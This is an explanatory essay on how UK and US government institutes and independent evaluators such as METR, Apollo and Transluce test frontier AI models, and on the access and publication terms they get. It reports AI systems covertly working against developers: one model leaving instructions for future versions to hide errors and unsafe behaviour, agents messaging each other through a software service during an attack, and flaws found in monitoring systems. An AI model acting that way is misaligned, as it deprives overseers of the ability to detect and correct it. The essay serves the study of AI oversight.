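Japan opened an institute in February 2024, inside a state technology agency. Singapore gave the job to a research centre at Nanyang Technological University that May. Canada and South Korea followed in November. Canada set aside C$50 million over five years, and South Korea placed its institute inside a government electronics laboratory. None of the four began as a regulator, so like AISI they depend largely on what developers choose to share. They probably have less influence than AISI over American companies, since AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos Preview for testing in April.

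These institutes belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which met in Seoul in July 2026 to continue work on common methods. In July 2025 AISI reported on a joint exercise in testing AI agents. The exercise covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, and was meant to improve testing methods, not to decide whether a particular model was safe.

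AISI also works with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Together they tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release in late 2024, and assessed Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, in July 2026. They found that Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models on cyber ability.

A joint conclusion like this one doesn't show whether two institutes would get the same result independently. To find out, they would have to agree on details that affect the score, such as the token limit, run the same test on the same model without seeing each other's scores, and then publish both sets. If two careful institutes still got different scores, the gap would help measure how much any single government's result depends on how it ran the test.

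Until institutes do this regularly, a government has limited grounds for accepting another country's test in place of its own. This matters most for the smaller institutes, which can't test every model and would benefit from relying on others. It is also relevant to Washington's request, because a delay to AISI's testing would do less harm if AISI and CAISI reliably produced the same scores and CAISI shared its results.

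### Does advice need powers behind it?

Supporters of the British approach can argue that companies show more to an adviser than to a regulator. OpenAI let AISI read Astra's private reasoning and test it without its usual filters. AISI has also tested the systems that AI companies use to monitor their own models. If AISI could block a release, a company might show it only what the law required. This is plausible, but companies also benefit from cooperating, because AISI's red team finds weaknesses they have missed. They would still want that help under a stricter system.

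A better argument for an institute that only advises is that it can replace a test as soon as the test stops being informative. The models AISI tests went from the first complete attack on The Last Ones to regular success on a much harder network in under eight months. If Parliament had written the April test into law, the strongest models would soon have made it useless. But a law could leave the institute the same freedom by giving it powers without specifying which tests to use.

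The argument that legal powers would put off staff is weaker. AISI has attracted people who could earn far more elsewhere, and some of them might not want to work for a regulator. But pay and the chance to do serious research probably matter more to them than the institute's legal powers, and medicines regulators also employ skilled scientists.

The argument against relying on advice is that a company can ignore it. In June 2026 a member of the House of Lords claimed that AISI had found ways around the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos before their launch, including ways to extract instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had gone ahead with the release anyway. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* records the exchange, in which the peer called for a statutory power to delay or prevent such launches. The minister confirmed that AISI had tested both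 models before launch, but this doesn't show that Anthropic ignored the findings, since it may have fixed the weaknesses first. Outsiders can't easily check because AISI keeps much of its work private.

An advisory body can also be hard to hold to account. In September 2026 Byrne, the chair of the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, complained that AISI had taken almost two months to confirm a request for a meeting, then offered a date when MPs would be away. He told the institute that public bodies should not treat Parliament this way (Byrne 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). Such scrutiny would matter more if AISI had more legal power.

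The government has considered a bill that would make companies' voluntary safety commitments binding and put AISI at arm's length from ministers, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether AISI would get statutory powers, the minister replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point where people use them, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). That approach doesn't cover dangers that arise before anyone uses a product, including those that AISI tests for.

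Parliament could give AISI the right to see a model without the right to block it. AISI would then no longer have to rely on goodwill for access, and the company would still make the release decision. This would help with a reluctant developer that wanted to sell in Britain. It would have helped less with the request from Washington, because a company facing conflicting demands from the two governments could have kept its model off the British market, and AISI would still have had nothing to test.

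## How does the US government test models?

The US government tests AI models in two ways. A small centre in the Commerce Department examines them under agreements with developers. An executive order of June 2026 added a classified process for testing their cyber abilities. The National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic spying and code-breaking agency, makes the main decisions in that process. Both kinds of testing are voluntary for developers, and the government publishes little about the results.

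### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

The Commerce Department's centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement laboratory. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration announced in November 2023. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. On 29 September 2026, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), Trump signed an order replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". By 12 October the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

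The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) made its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that CAISI later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. In May 2026 it added agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. The new agreements allow tests before and after release, and developers may supply versions with their safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. Later that month the Commerce Department removed its description of these agreements from its website without explanation, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes. The agreements may well still be in force.

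The centre's best-known reports concern Chinese open-weight models. It published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025 and another of DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, credits this work with warning American businesses about serious security flaws. The centre has also assessed GLM-5.2 but revealed little about how it evaluates models, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. So American companies choosing a model can find the US government's assessment of DeepSeek more easily than its assessment of the latest models from OpenAI or Anthropic.

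The centre's $10 million a year is about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to an Associated Press story that América TeVé carried in Spanish. The extra £120 million that Britain promised its institute in October would fund the American centre for more than 14 years at its current budget. OpenAI is among those asking policymakers to give the American centre more money.

Testing is also getting harder. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on agent evaluations, told the AP that there is still no standard way to test how safely AI agents act in the real world. For example, a test that checks only whether an agent booked the right flight could miss a huge mistake the agent made along the way.

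### Directors, reports and the White House

In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became the centre's director and left four days later. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House had him removed after realising he had worked for Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the administration. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, wrote to the commerce secretary about reports that the White House had forced out both men. But a department official said Fall's appointment had been interim from the start, according to Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over temporarily, and in November the centre still had no permanent head.

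Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that officials told the centre in June to pause public reports on its model reviews while they carried out the new executive order. The centre and the UK's institute still published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July. It found that the Chinese model's safeguards did not stop the model from attempting offensive cyber operations.

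Khanna also complains that the centre's latest evaluations of Chinese models no longer report on propaganda and censorship. In its own AI Action Plan, the administration had told the centre to study both and to publish its findings where appropriate. Overall, the evidence suggests that the centre still publishes some findings, but that officials now choose which ones the public sees.

By the autumn the centre's staff were also answering to the White House. On 12 October CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report by The Information, a technology news site, that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs science and technology policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with the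 Commerce Department. On 8 November PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), the English version of the AP story, reported that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The AP cited two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff.

Critics told the AP they feared that the White House might change or suppress findings to please technology companies. Others thought that working closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. Both outcomes are possible, and the AP gives no example of an altered finding. The informality is a problem either way, because if a report disappeared, the commerce secretary would be formally responsible for a decision that somebody at the White House might have made, and Congress would have trouble finding out who had made it.

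### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to create classified benchmarks for AI models' cyber abilities and a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to models. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to defend civilian networks, share the work. They must consult the Commerce Department, through NIST, but the order does not mention CAISI. Even the consulting role was a late addition to the draft, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

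A model whose cyber abilities reach a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director sets that threshold after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. The rest of the process is voluntary for developers.

| Step | What the order provides | What its text doesn't specify |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the threshold | The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials | The level of ability, which officials set through a classified process |
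| Assessing a model | A developer can ask the government whether its model qualifies | Who runs the tests, and with how much elicitation |
| Government access | Up to 30 days before the developer gives the model to other trusted partners | What happens if testers find a serious danger |
| Early access for trusted partners | The developer and the government choose the partners together | Who can qualify |
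| General release | No licence or approval needed | Any minimum delay |

The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, not the public release. The order is meant to give these partners early access so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. A developer that planned to release a model to a group of banks and power companies on 1 July could give the government access from 1 June, then release the model to everyone in August. A May draft would have allowed the government up to 90 days, BGR reports, while some in the industry wanted 14.

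Thirty days is long enough for many automated cyber tests. GPT-6 Astra typically needed less than two days for each attack on the UK institute's hardest simulated network. Thirty days would be too short for a trial with human participants, such as the eight-week laboratory study of novices in biology. But the order's benchmarks cover only cyber abilities, so a model that was unusually good at helping someone make a virus but poor at breaking into computers would not count as a covered frontier model.

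The order also states that its section on frontier models does not authorise any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. Testers who found a danger could warn the developer, but the order would give them no new power to delay the release or demand a fix.

The order leaves the government's older powers in place. Ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, and the department lifted the controls on 30 June. In an August letter, five senators called the administration's approach "ad hoc and unpredictable" and asked which officials make such decisions, by what standard, and how a company can appeal (U.S. Senate, 2026).

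This episode makes the framework less voluntary in practice. A developer can refuse to show the government a model, but it knows that the government can cut off its foreign customers overnight. The law firm Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026), an interview with American lawyers, suggests to businesses that a developer's participation could reduce the risk of such disruption but would not guarantee against it.

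### The unpublished framework

Officials met the order's deadline of 1 August. Two days later, CBS News reported that the framework was final and that the White House would discuss it with industry the next day (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). According to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026), the White House would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. It had still not released the text by 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

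Without the framework's text, outsiders can't tell what a developer agrees to when it joins, or how the NSA and the Commerce Department's centre, CAISSI, divide the work. CNA reports only that CAISSI "plays a role". In September, Washington asked to test new models before the UK's institute did. This suggests that some government testing was under way, but it doesn't show that the tests followed this framework.

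Developers may not know much more about the threshold. The order lets officials share assessments with them "as appropriate", so a company might learn that its model qualifies but not how far above the threshold it is. The company would then find it hard to predict whether its next model will qualify, or to challenge a result it thinks is wrong.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. It commits each company to four layers of checks, as described in Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The company monitors its models during training and use, partly to stop them from hacking other systems. An internal team checks the monitoring and fixes any problems. An independent external auditor assesses the controls,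 and an independent committee of the board receives reports from the team and the auditor.

Trump called these standards "morally binding", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, and praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing". The accord has no legal force. It suggests only that writing the steps into law may make sense "over time", while some bills already before Congress would require outside review. The AP reported in November that the administration had not explained how it would oversee the companies' compliance.

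None of the four layers involves a government tester. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology group, asked the AP what role government tests have if the biggest companies are setting up their own evaluations or hiring outsiders. One answer is that government tests could evaluate risks that an audit of controls doesn't examine. An auditor could confirm that a company's monitoring works as designed without finding out whether its newest model can break into a power company.

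The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Crowell & Moring warns that this could raise competition-law concerns, because plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating to slow development.

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It has 120 days, until early February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, told the AP that appointing Clayton and the Pentagon's technology chief shows that the government sees model safety as a national security matter that calls for secrecy. He thinks this overshadows risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. However, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, also helps lead the group.

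### Should the NSA check its own standard?

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a policy paper by Mingyan Liu, objects that under the order the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides whether a model meets it, so nobody outside the process with the right expertise can catch a mistake. The order explicitly gives the director only the first job, and says that developers may ask "the Federal Government" whether a particular model qualifies. Liu's interpretation is still the natural one, because the order names no other official to decide.

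An outside tester might catch a mistake that the NSA misses. Suppose, for example, that the NSA's threshold is half the tasks in its benchmark, and a new model solves 40% with the NSA's harness but would solve 60% with the developer's. If only the NSA runs the test, the model falls short of the threshold, and the government doesn't ask for early access to it. A second tester who tried both harnesses would find that the model exceeds the threshold.

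Liu proposes that the Pentagon appoint federally funded research and development centres as assessors. Universities, non-profits and companies run these centres under long-term arrangements with government agencies. Twelve agencies sponsor the 42 centres, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*. Liu's candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and a security centre run by the non-profit MITRE. They already have secure buildings and have worked on AI and cybersecurity. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess.

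Federal agencies would still make the final decision. Liu compares this to FedRAMP, the programme for approving cloud services for government use, in which outside assessors examine a service before officials authorise it. She also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners. At present a hospital or bank can't tell whether it could qualify for early access, and outsiders can't check whether officials have chosen partners fairly.

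The proposal would help most with technical errors and less with political pressure, because the assessors would be independent of the developers but not of the government. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, so a centre that relied on Pentagon funding would be checking its sponsor's work. Liu accepts that another assessor would take time and money, but considers this manageable because the centres already have contracts and staff. Time may be the bigger difficulty. If the assessor needed ten of the government's 30 days, the agencies would have only 20 left for their own tests and their decision.

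### The case for secrecy

There are good reasons to keep some of this work classified. Testers with security clearances can know how foreign governments attack American networks and which weaknesses in military systems matter most, so they can test for dangers that a public evaluator wouldn't know about. Budd, who wants CAISI to publish more, still describes the NSA's expertise as "critical".

Secrecy can also keep a test useful for longer, because developers can't train on a benchmark they have never seen. But if officials send their questions to a model on the developer's own computers, the developer could end up with a copy. A published report could also show attackers which model is best at a particular kind of attack.

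Critics compare AI with other products that the government checks. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* points out that decisions on drugs, vehicles and environmental permits involve some mix of published criteria, public comment and records that courts or independent experts can review. The AP cites crash tests, whose data a federal agency shares with the public. The comparison is imperfect because a detailed account of a successful cyberattack could help attackers, while crash-test data is of little use to them.

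But that danger justifies hiding only the tasks, the flaws that models find and perhaps the exact threshold. The government could still publish which models it tested, for how long and whether they reached the threshold. OpenAI has published a description of its own Critical level and announced that Astra met it, so it would be hard to argue that the government must keep similar results secret. Publication also exposes mistakes, such as the configuration error in the UK institute's hardest network test. If the NSA made the same error in a classified test, only people with clearance could notice it.

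Budd's letter proposes a compromise in which the NSA and the Commerce Department's centre work together and the centre publishes as much as it safely can. This would combine the NSA's secret knowledge with the centre's existing agreements with the main developers. The White House would have to let the centre publish again.

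## What are independent evaluators allowed to see and publish?

Independent evaluators can examine only what a developer agrees to show them, and the developer often has a say in what they publish. OpenAI has let outside groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4, to supplement its own evaluations. But TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* reports that, until recently, companies usually brought in outsiders shortly before a launch. In October and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that outside teams would work inside their offices. The terms of these arrangements vary so much that readers need to know them to judge the value of an evaluator's report.

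### What each level of access can show

With the simplest kind of access, an evaluator can send a model questions and read its answers. If the model has been released, the evaluator may not need the developer's help. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists assessments of the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen that METR made with no company involvement. An evaluator with this access can prove that a model has a dangerous ability, or that someone can get past its filters. But if the model refuses a task, the evaluator can't tell whether the model is able to do it.

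In 2024, Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need more than black-box access. With "white-box" access, an auditor can study a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its internal activity, and can train it further to bring out hidden abilities. "Outside-the-box" access covers how the developer built and uses the model, including its data, code, documents and internal test results. They also suggested technical, physical and legal safeguards to stop such audits from leaking a company's secrets.

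METR's access when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 fell between these extremes. OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version without the usual safeguards, and the model's raw chain of thought. When a model doesn't refuse, the tester can rule out refusal as the cause of a low score. The raw chain of thought can help show whether a model knew it was breaking the rules of a task. But METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's account before publication.

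An evaluator needs records of a model's training to find out why it behaves as it does. Apollo Research wants outsiders to examine earlier checkpoints, the model's attempts at training tasks, the rewards it received, and how the developer responded to warning signs. This evidence could support or refute a claim that training didn't teach the model to cheat, and could show whether a good test result is genuine. According to TecnoAndroid, John Steidley of Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that without training data, outsiders can't tell whether a developer trained a model specifically to do well on a test of whether it resists being shut down.

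Other claims are about the company, such as a developer's claim that it would catch a misbehaving agent within minutes. To check this, an evaluator needs to see the monitoring system's code and the records of past alerts, and to interview the staff who handle them. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, argues that these interviews also help evaluators learn what they forgot to ask about.

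In January 2026, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) proposed a scale for comparing audits. Its four AI Assurance Levels run from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous checking that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Without such a scale, a developer could call a model "independently assessed" whether outsiders asked questions for a week or worked in its offices for a year.

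### METR's report on four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, assesses four companies instead of individual models. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* names them as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their raw chains of thought. Each also shared non-public information about what those models could do, how the company used and monitored AI internally, and how fast the technology was progressing. METR combined this with its own tests and published sources, and designed the exercise to be repeated periodically.

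This suits dangers that arise inside a company, because a model that only staff use has no release date to prompt a test. METR could also reuse the work. When METR tested Sol in June, OpenAI supplied updated answers to key claims from the questionnaire METR had written for the report.

METR wrote a private report for each of the companies, and each company approved what non-public information METR could disclose. Readers of the public version therefore have to take some of the evidence on trust. They also can't judge how much a company had to hide by how much METR published about it, since that depends partly on what the company approved.

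### Six days at OpenAI

The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had limited time as well as limited access. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another non-profit, at first had only two days at OpenAI's offices, according to Mother Jones. OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days. The agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. If the three investigators had divided these among themselves and read for eight hours a day, they would have had about seven seconds for each one.

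They gave much of the analysis to AI agents instead. They conceded in their report that these agents have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident, hard to understand or missing key details. He also admitted that there are no good methods yet for understanding what a large group of AI agents is doing and why. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues point out in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* that the tools evaluators use to read such records also need to be evaluated.

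Investigators can check every message that an AI agent flags and discard the false alarms. Finding what the agent missed is harder. They could estimate how much it missed by reading a random sample of the material it passed over, but they may not have time. The missed material probably matters less for establishing that hundreds of agents took part, since their participation left many traces, than for explaining why they did. METR and OpenAI gave different explanations.

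METR and Redwood also tried a longer arrangement at OpenAI that summer. From 21 July to 11 August, each sent one researcher to look for weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could examine internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI had someone accompany them on site, and the company devices they used never left the premises.

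They found several new weaknesses. OpenAI told them it had fixed all those affecting the safeguards it was using, but they had not verified this. The weaknesses were in software that surrounds the model inside the company, so someone who could only send questions to a finished model would probably not have found them.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary, from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, the evaluators could not independently disclose these redactions. Readers who don't know that a company removed evidence may assume the summary is complete and treat its conclusions with less caution. METR and Redwood expected future evaluations to be more transparent, and several agreements made that autumn give evaluators more freedom to discuss redactions.

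### Anthropic's three tiers

On 14 October 2026, METR published a proposal for better terms. It asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, let evaluators publish promptly, and be open about redactions and limits on access. Private interviews matter because staff may be reluctant to describe a safety problem in front of a manager. For experiments on unreleased models, METR wanted roughly the same access to code and infrastructure that an employee studying the same questions would have.

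A day later, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR researchers roughly the same access as its own risk-assessment teams. They have company computers, office space and internal tools. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic's employees can share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged information and details of the models' architecture.

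METR is the only evaluator so far in the highest of three tiers, which Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes:

- **First tier:** evaluators investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.
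- **Second tier:** evaluators get more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, and the evaluators can challenge these in public.
- **Third tier:** evaluators get employee-like access, with publication rights similar to those in the second tier.

Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can make METR remove information in narrow categories defined in advance. METR can then say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the information. This gives METR a much stronger position than it had in June, when OpenAI's staff had to approve its account of Sol, or in the summer exercise at OpenAI.

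Excluding architecture could still matter. For example, METR might want to check a claim that a model's written reasoning would reveal any plan to deceive its developers. Whether that claim is true depends partly on how much the model can work out without writing anything down, which depends on its architecture. A person familiar with past dealings between evaluators and AI companies told Reuters that such exclusions are a common source of disputes, because information that a company considers crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks.

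Anthropic lists four conditions for evaluating the most advanced models: expertise, independence from the company, sufficient access, and freedom to publish without prior restrictions. Its definition of expertise includes the ability to notice when a test has failed because the model only pretended to be aligned. Its first tier doesn't meet the publishing condition, since SecureBio needs approval to publish. Anthropic has said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and stronger publication rights after the current review.

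Anthropic compares its scheme to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison holds for access but not for power, because bank examiners work for a regulator that can give a bank orders, while METR is at Anthropic by invitation.

### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the assessment, OpenAI will share resources such as checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and arrange discussions with its researchers. ITPro quotes OpenAI as saying the work also supports its commitments under the White House Accord.

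Apollo will study whether models could covertly work against their developers. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures the company's own tests may have missed. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, will review the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and cheating for reward. Goodfire, which analyses what happens inside AI models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs.

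Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some of what it learns. In the blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) says this looks a lot like contract work, which seems fair. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but outsiders shouldn't count it as an independent check in the same sense as the other three.

According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will see the raw reasoning of a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They will also see selected tests, a large number of transcripts from earlier training and test runs, and safety case documents. They can ask for more, and OpenAI decides whether to agree. Transluce will publish a list of what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

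Transluce controls what its report says, but OpenAI sees the report first and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board.

The ban on publishing results about internal models is a serious limit. OpenAI attributes most of the Hugging Face attack to a research model it never intended to release. If Transluce found similar behaviour in such a model, it could tell the committee but not the public. The committee could act on the finding, but outsiders wouldn't know whether it had been warned, so they couldn't ask how it had responded.

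Apollo will publish two reports, one on what training rewarded and the other on evaluations, internal use and whether OpenAI could detect subversion. OpenAI can redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it cannot redact a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee told it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how this limits the conclusions.

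Suppose an engineer told Apollo that staff had switched off an alarm during a training run because it went off too often. Apollo could publish this if it found the change in the system's records. If there were no record and OpenAI declined to confirm the story, Apollo could report only that OpenAI had refused to confirm something relevant. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings, but it also gives the company the most control over what Apollo can publish about poorly documented events.

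| Agreement | Length | Team, and who approves it | Models covered | What the developer can keep out of print | If they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December 2026 | Transluce staff; OpenAI approves each one | A handful, at least one of them internal | Intellectual property, other non-public information, and all results on internal models | Transluce can go to OpenAI's executives, then to the board committee, or directly to the committee if necessary |
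| Apollo at OpenAI | Four months | Six people; approval unclear | Selected public and unreleased models and checkpoints | Confidential information, and unconfirmed information from staff | Apollo can explain publicly how redactions and refusals affect its conclusions |
| METR at OpenAI | Unclear | Unclear | Checkpoints from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Unclear | Unclear |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Unclear | Interpretability researchers; approval unclear | Models in training | Unclear | Unclear |
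| METR at Anthropic | Unclear | Six people; approval unclear | Not limited to one model | Information in narrow categories defined in advance | METR can say publicly whether redactions were justified |

Mother Jones points out that OpenAI left METR's "agreed access, resources, and safety arrangements" undefined. It finds the details of Goodfire's assessment the vaguest of the four, and quotes Goodfire's description as an example. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed in October, but METR can choose its own priorities within the training run. OpenAI and METR have also agreed in principle on another assessment of OpenAI's monitoring system.

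### How to assess a claim

Apollo's assessment starts from claims that OpenAI would need to establish, such as that training did not reward subversion. Apollo defines subversion as a model's attempts to get around the mechanisms meant to keep it, or later versions of it, under control. In one example, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI found that during training GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions for its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users.

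For each claim, an assessor can work out what would prove it wrong and then ask for access to the places where that evidence would be. Apollo's four claims might lead to searches like these:

| Claim | What would count against it | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not reward subversion | A model earned a reward after getting around a control | Training tasks, the model's attempts and its rewards |
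| Strong tests do not bring out subversion | A model tries it in a test that Apollo designed | Checkpoints that Apollo can question freely |
| Models have not attempted it in internal use | A confirmed attempt by an agent working for OpenAI's staff | Usage logs, alerts and the staff who handled them |
| OpenAI would detect reasoning about it | The monitoring system misses an attempt that Apollo set up | Raw reasoning and the monitoring system |

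This method makes gaps in access easier to see. If OpenAI withheld the usage logs, for instance, Apollo could report that it could not assess the claim about internal use. Apollo has promised to list the questions it couldn't assess. A reader of a general review of a model's safety might never learn that the logs were missing.

A claim that something has never happened is especially hard to support. Suppose Apollo read 3,000 randomly chosen sessions of internal use and found no attempted subversion. By the formula used earlier for repeated test runs, the true rate would probably be below 0.1%. If OpenAI's staff had run a million sessions, there could still have been as many as 1,000 attempts. This limit holds only if Apollo recognised every attempt in the sessions it read. If OpenAI had chosen those sessions, Apollo could not use the calculation to estimate the rate in the rest.

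The method can also miss dangers that no claim covers, because Apollo's access is limited to the agreed claims, models and periods. Before May 2026, few people would have thought to test a claim that OpenAI's agents could not use a software-installation service to send one another messages. METR's assessment is better suited to finding such dangers, because METR can search one large training run for any kind of misaligned behaviour and change its priorities as it learns more. However, the assessment will provide less evidence about whether OpenAI's other models are safe.

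### Is this the access Altman promised?

In September 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many AI safety researchers think the November agreements fall well short of this. Von Arx complains that the assessors' access is very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seem to be really allowed to talk to employees. None of the four can read the company's internal Slack messages.

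Apollo can speak freely only with employees OpenAI approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee worried about a safety problem might therefore not come forward. At Anthropic, by contrast, employees can talk to METR's researchers much as they would to a colleague.

Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, argues that a truly independent investigation would not let OpenAI decide so much of what the assessors examine. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to run it and the company chose credible partners. But he concludes that it doesn't meet Altman's commitment, and notes that OpenAI mentioned the White House Accord in its announcement but not the September pledge.

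OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and that they have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, argues that the company is sharing the sensitive tools and models that matter most for the safety claims under assessment. Reuters reported in October that AI companies also worry that evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals.

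These are reasonable arguments for starting with a pilot, but they don't show that OpenAI has kept the promise. Transluce writes that its access "is not comparable to" an employee's. The lack of standards has also been a weaker excuse since October, when METR published a proposal and Anthropic gave six outsiders much broader access. Concern about leaks could justify company-issued devices and a ban on copying files, but it doesn't explain as well why an assessor already trusted with source code and training data can't speak freely to the people who wrote them.

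The narrower access may still be enough for some of the work. Apollo can check whether training rewarded subversion by looking mainly at tasks, rewards and the model's recorded attempts, provided that OpenAI supplies all the relevant ones. But without reading staff messages or talking to people whom OpenAI had not chosen, it would find it much harder to establish that staff had noticed a problem and done nothing, as happened before the Hugging Face attack. TecnoAndroid reports that Apollo itself has called for employee-level access to all relevant data, logs and documents, so that an assessment would work even if a developer tried to hide unfavourable information.

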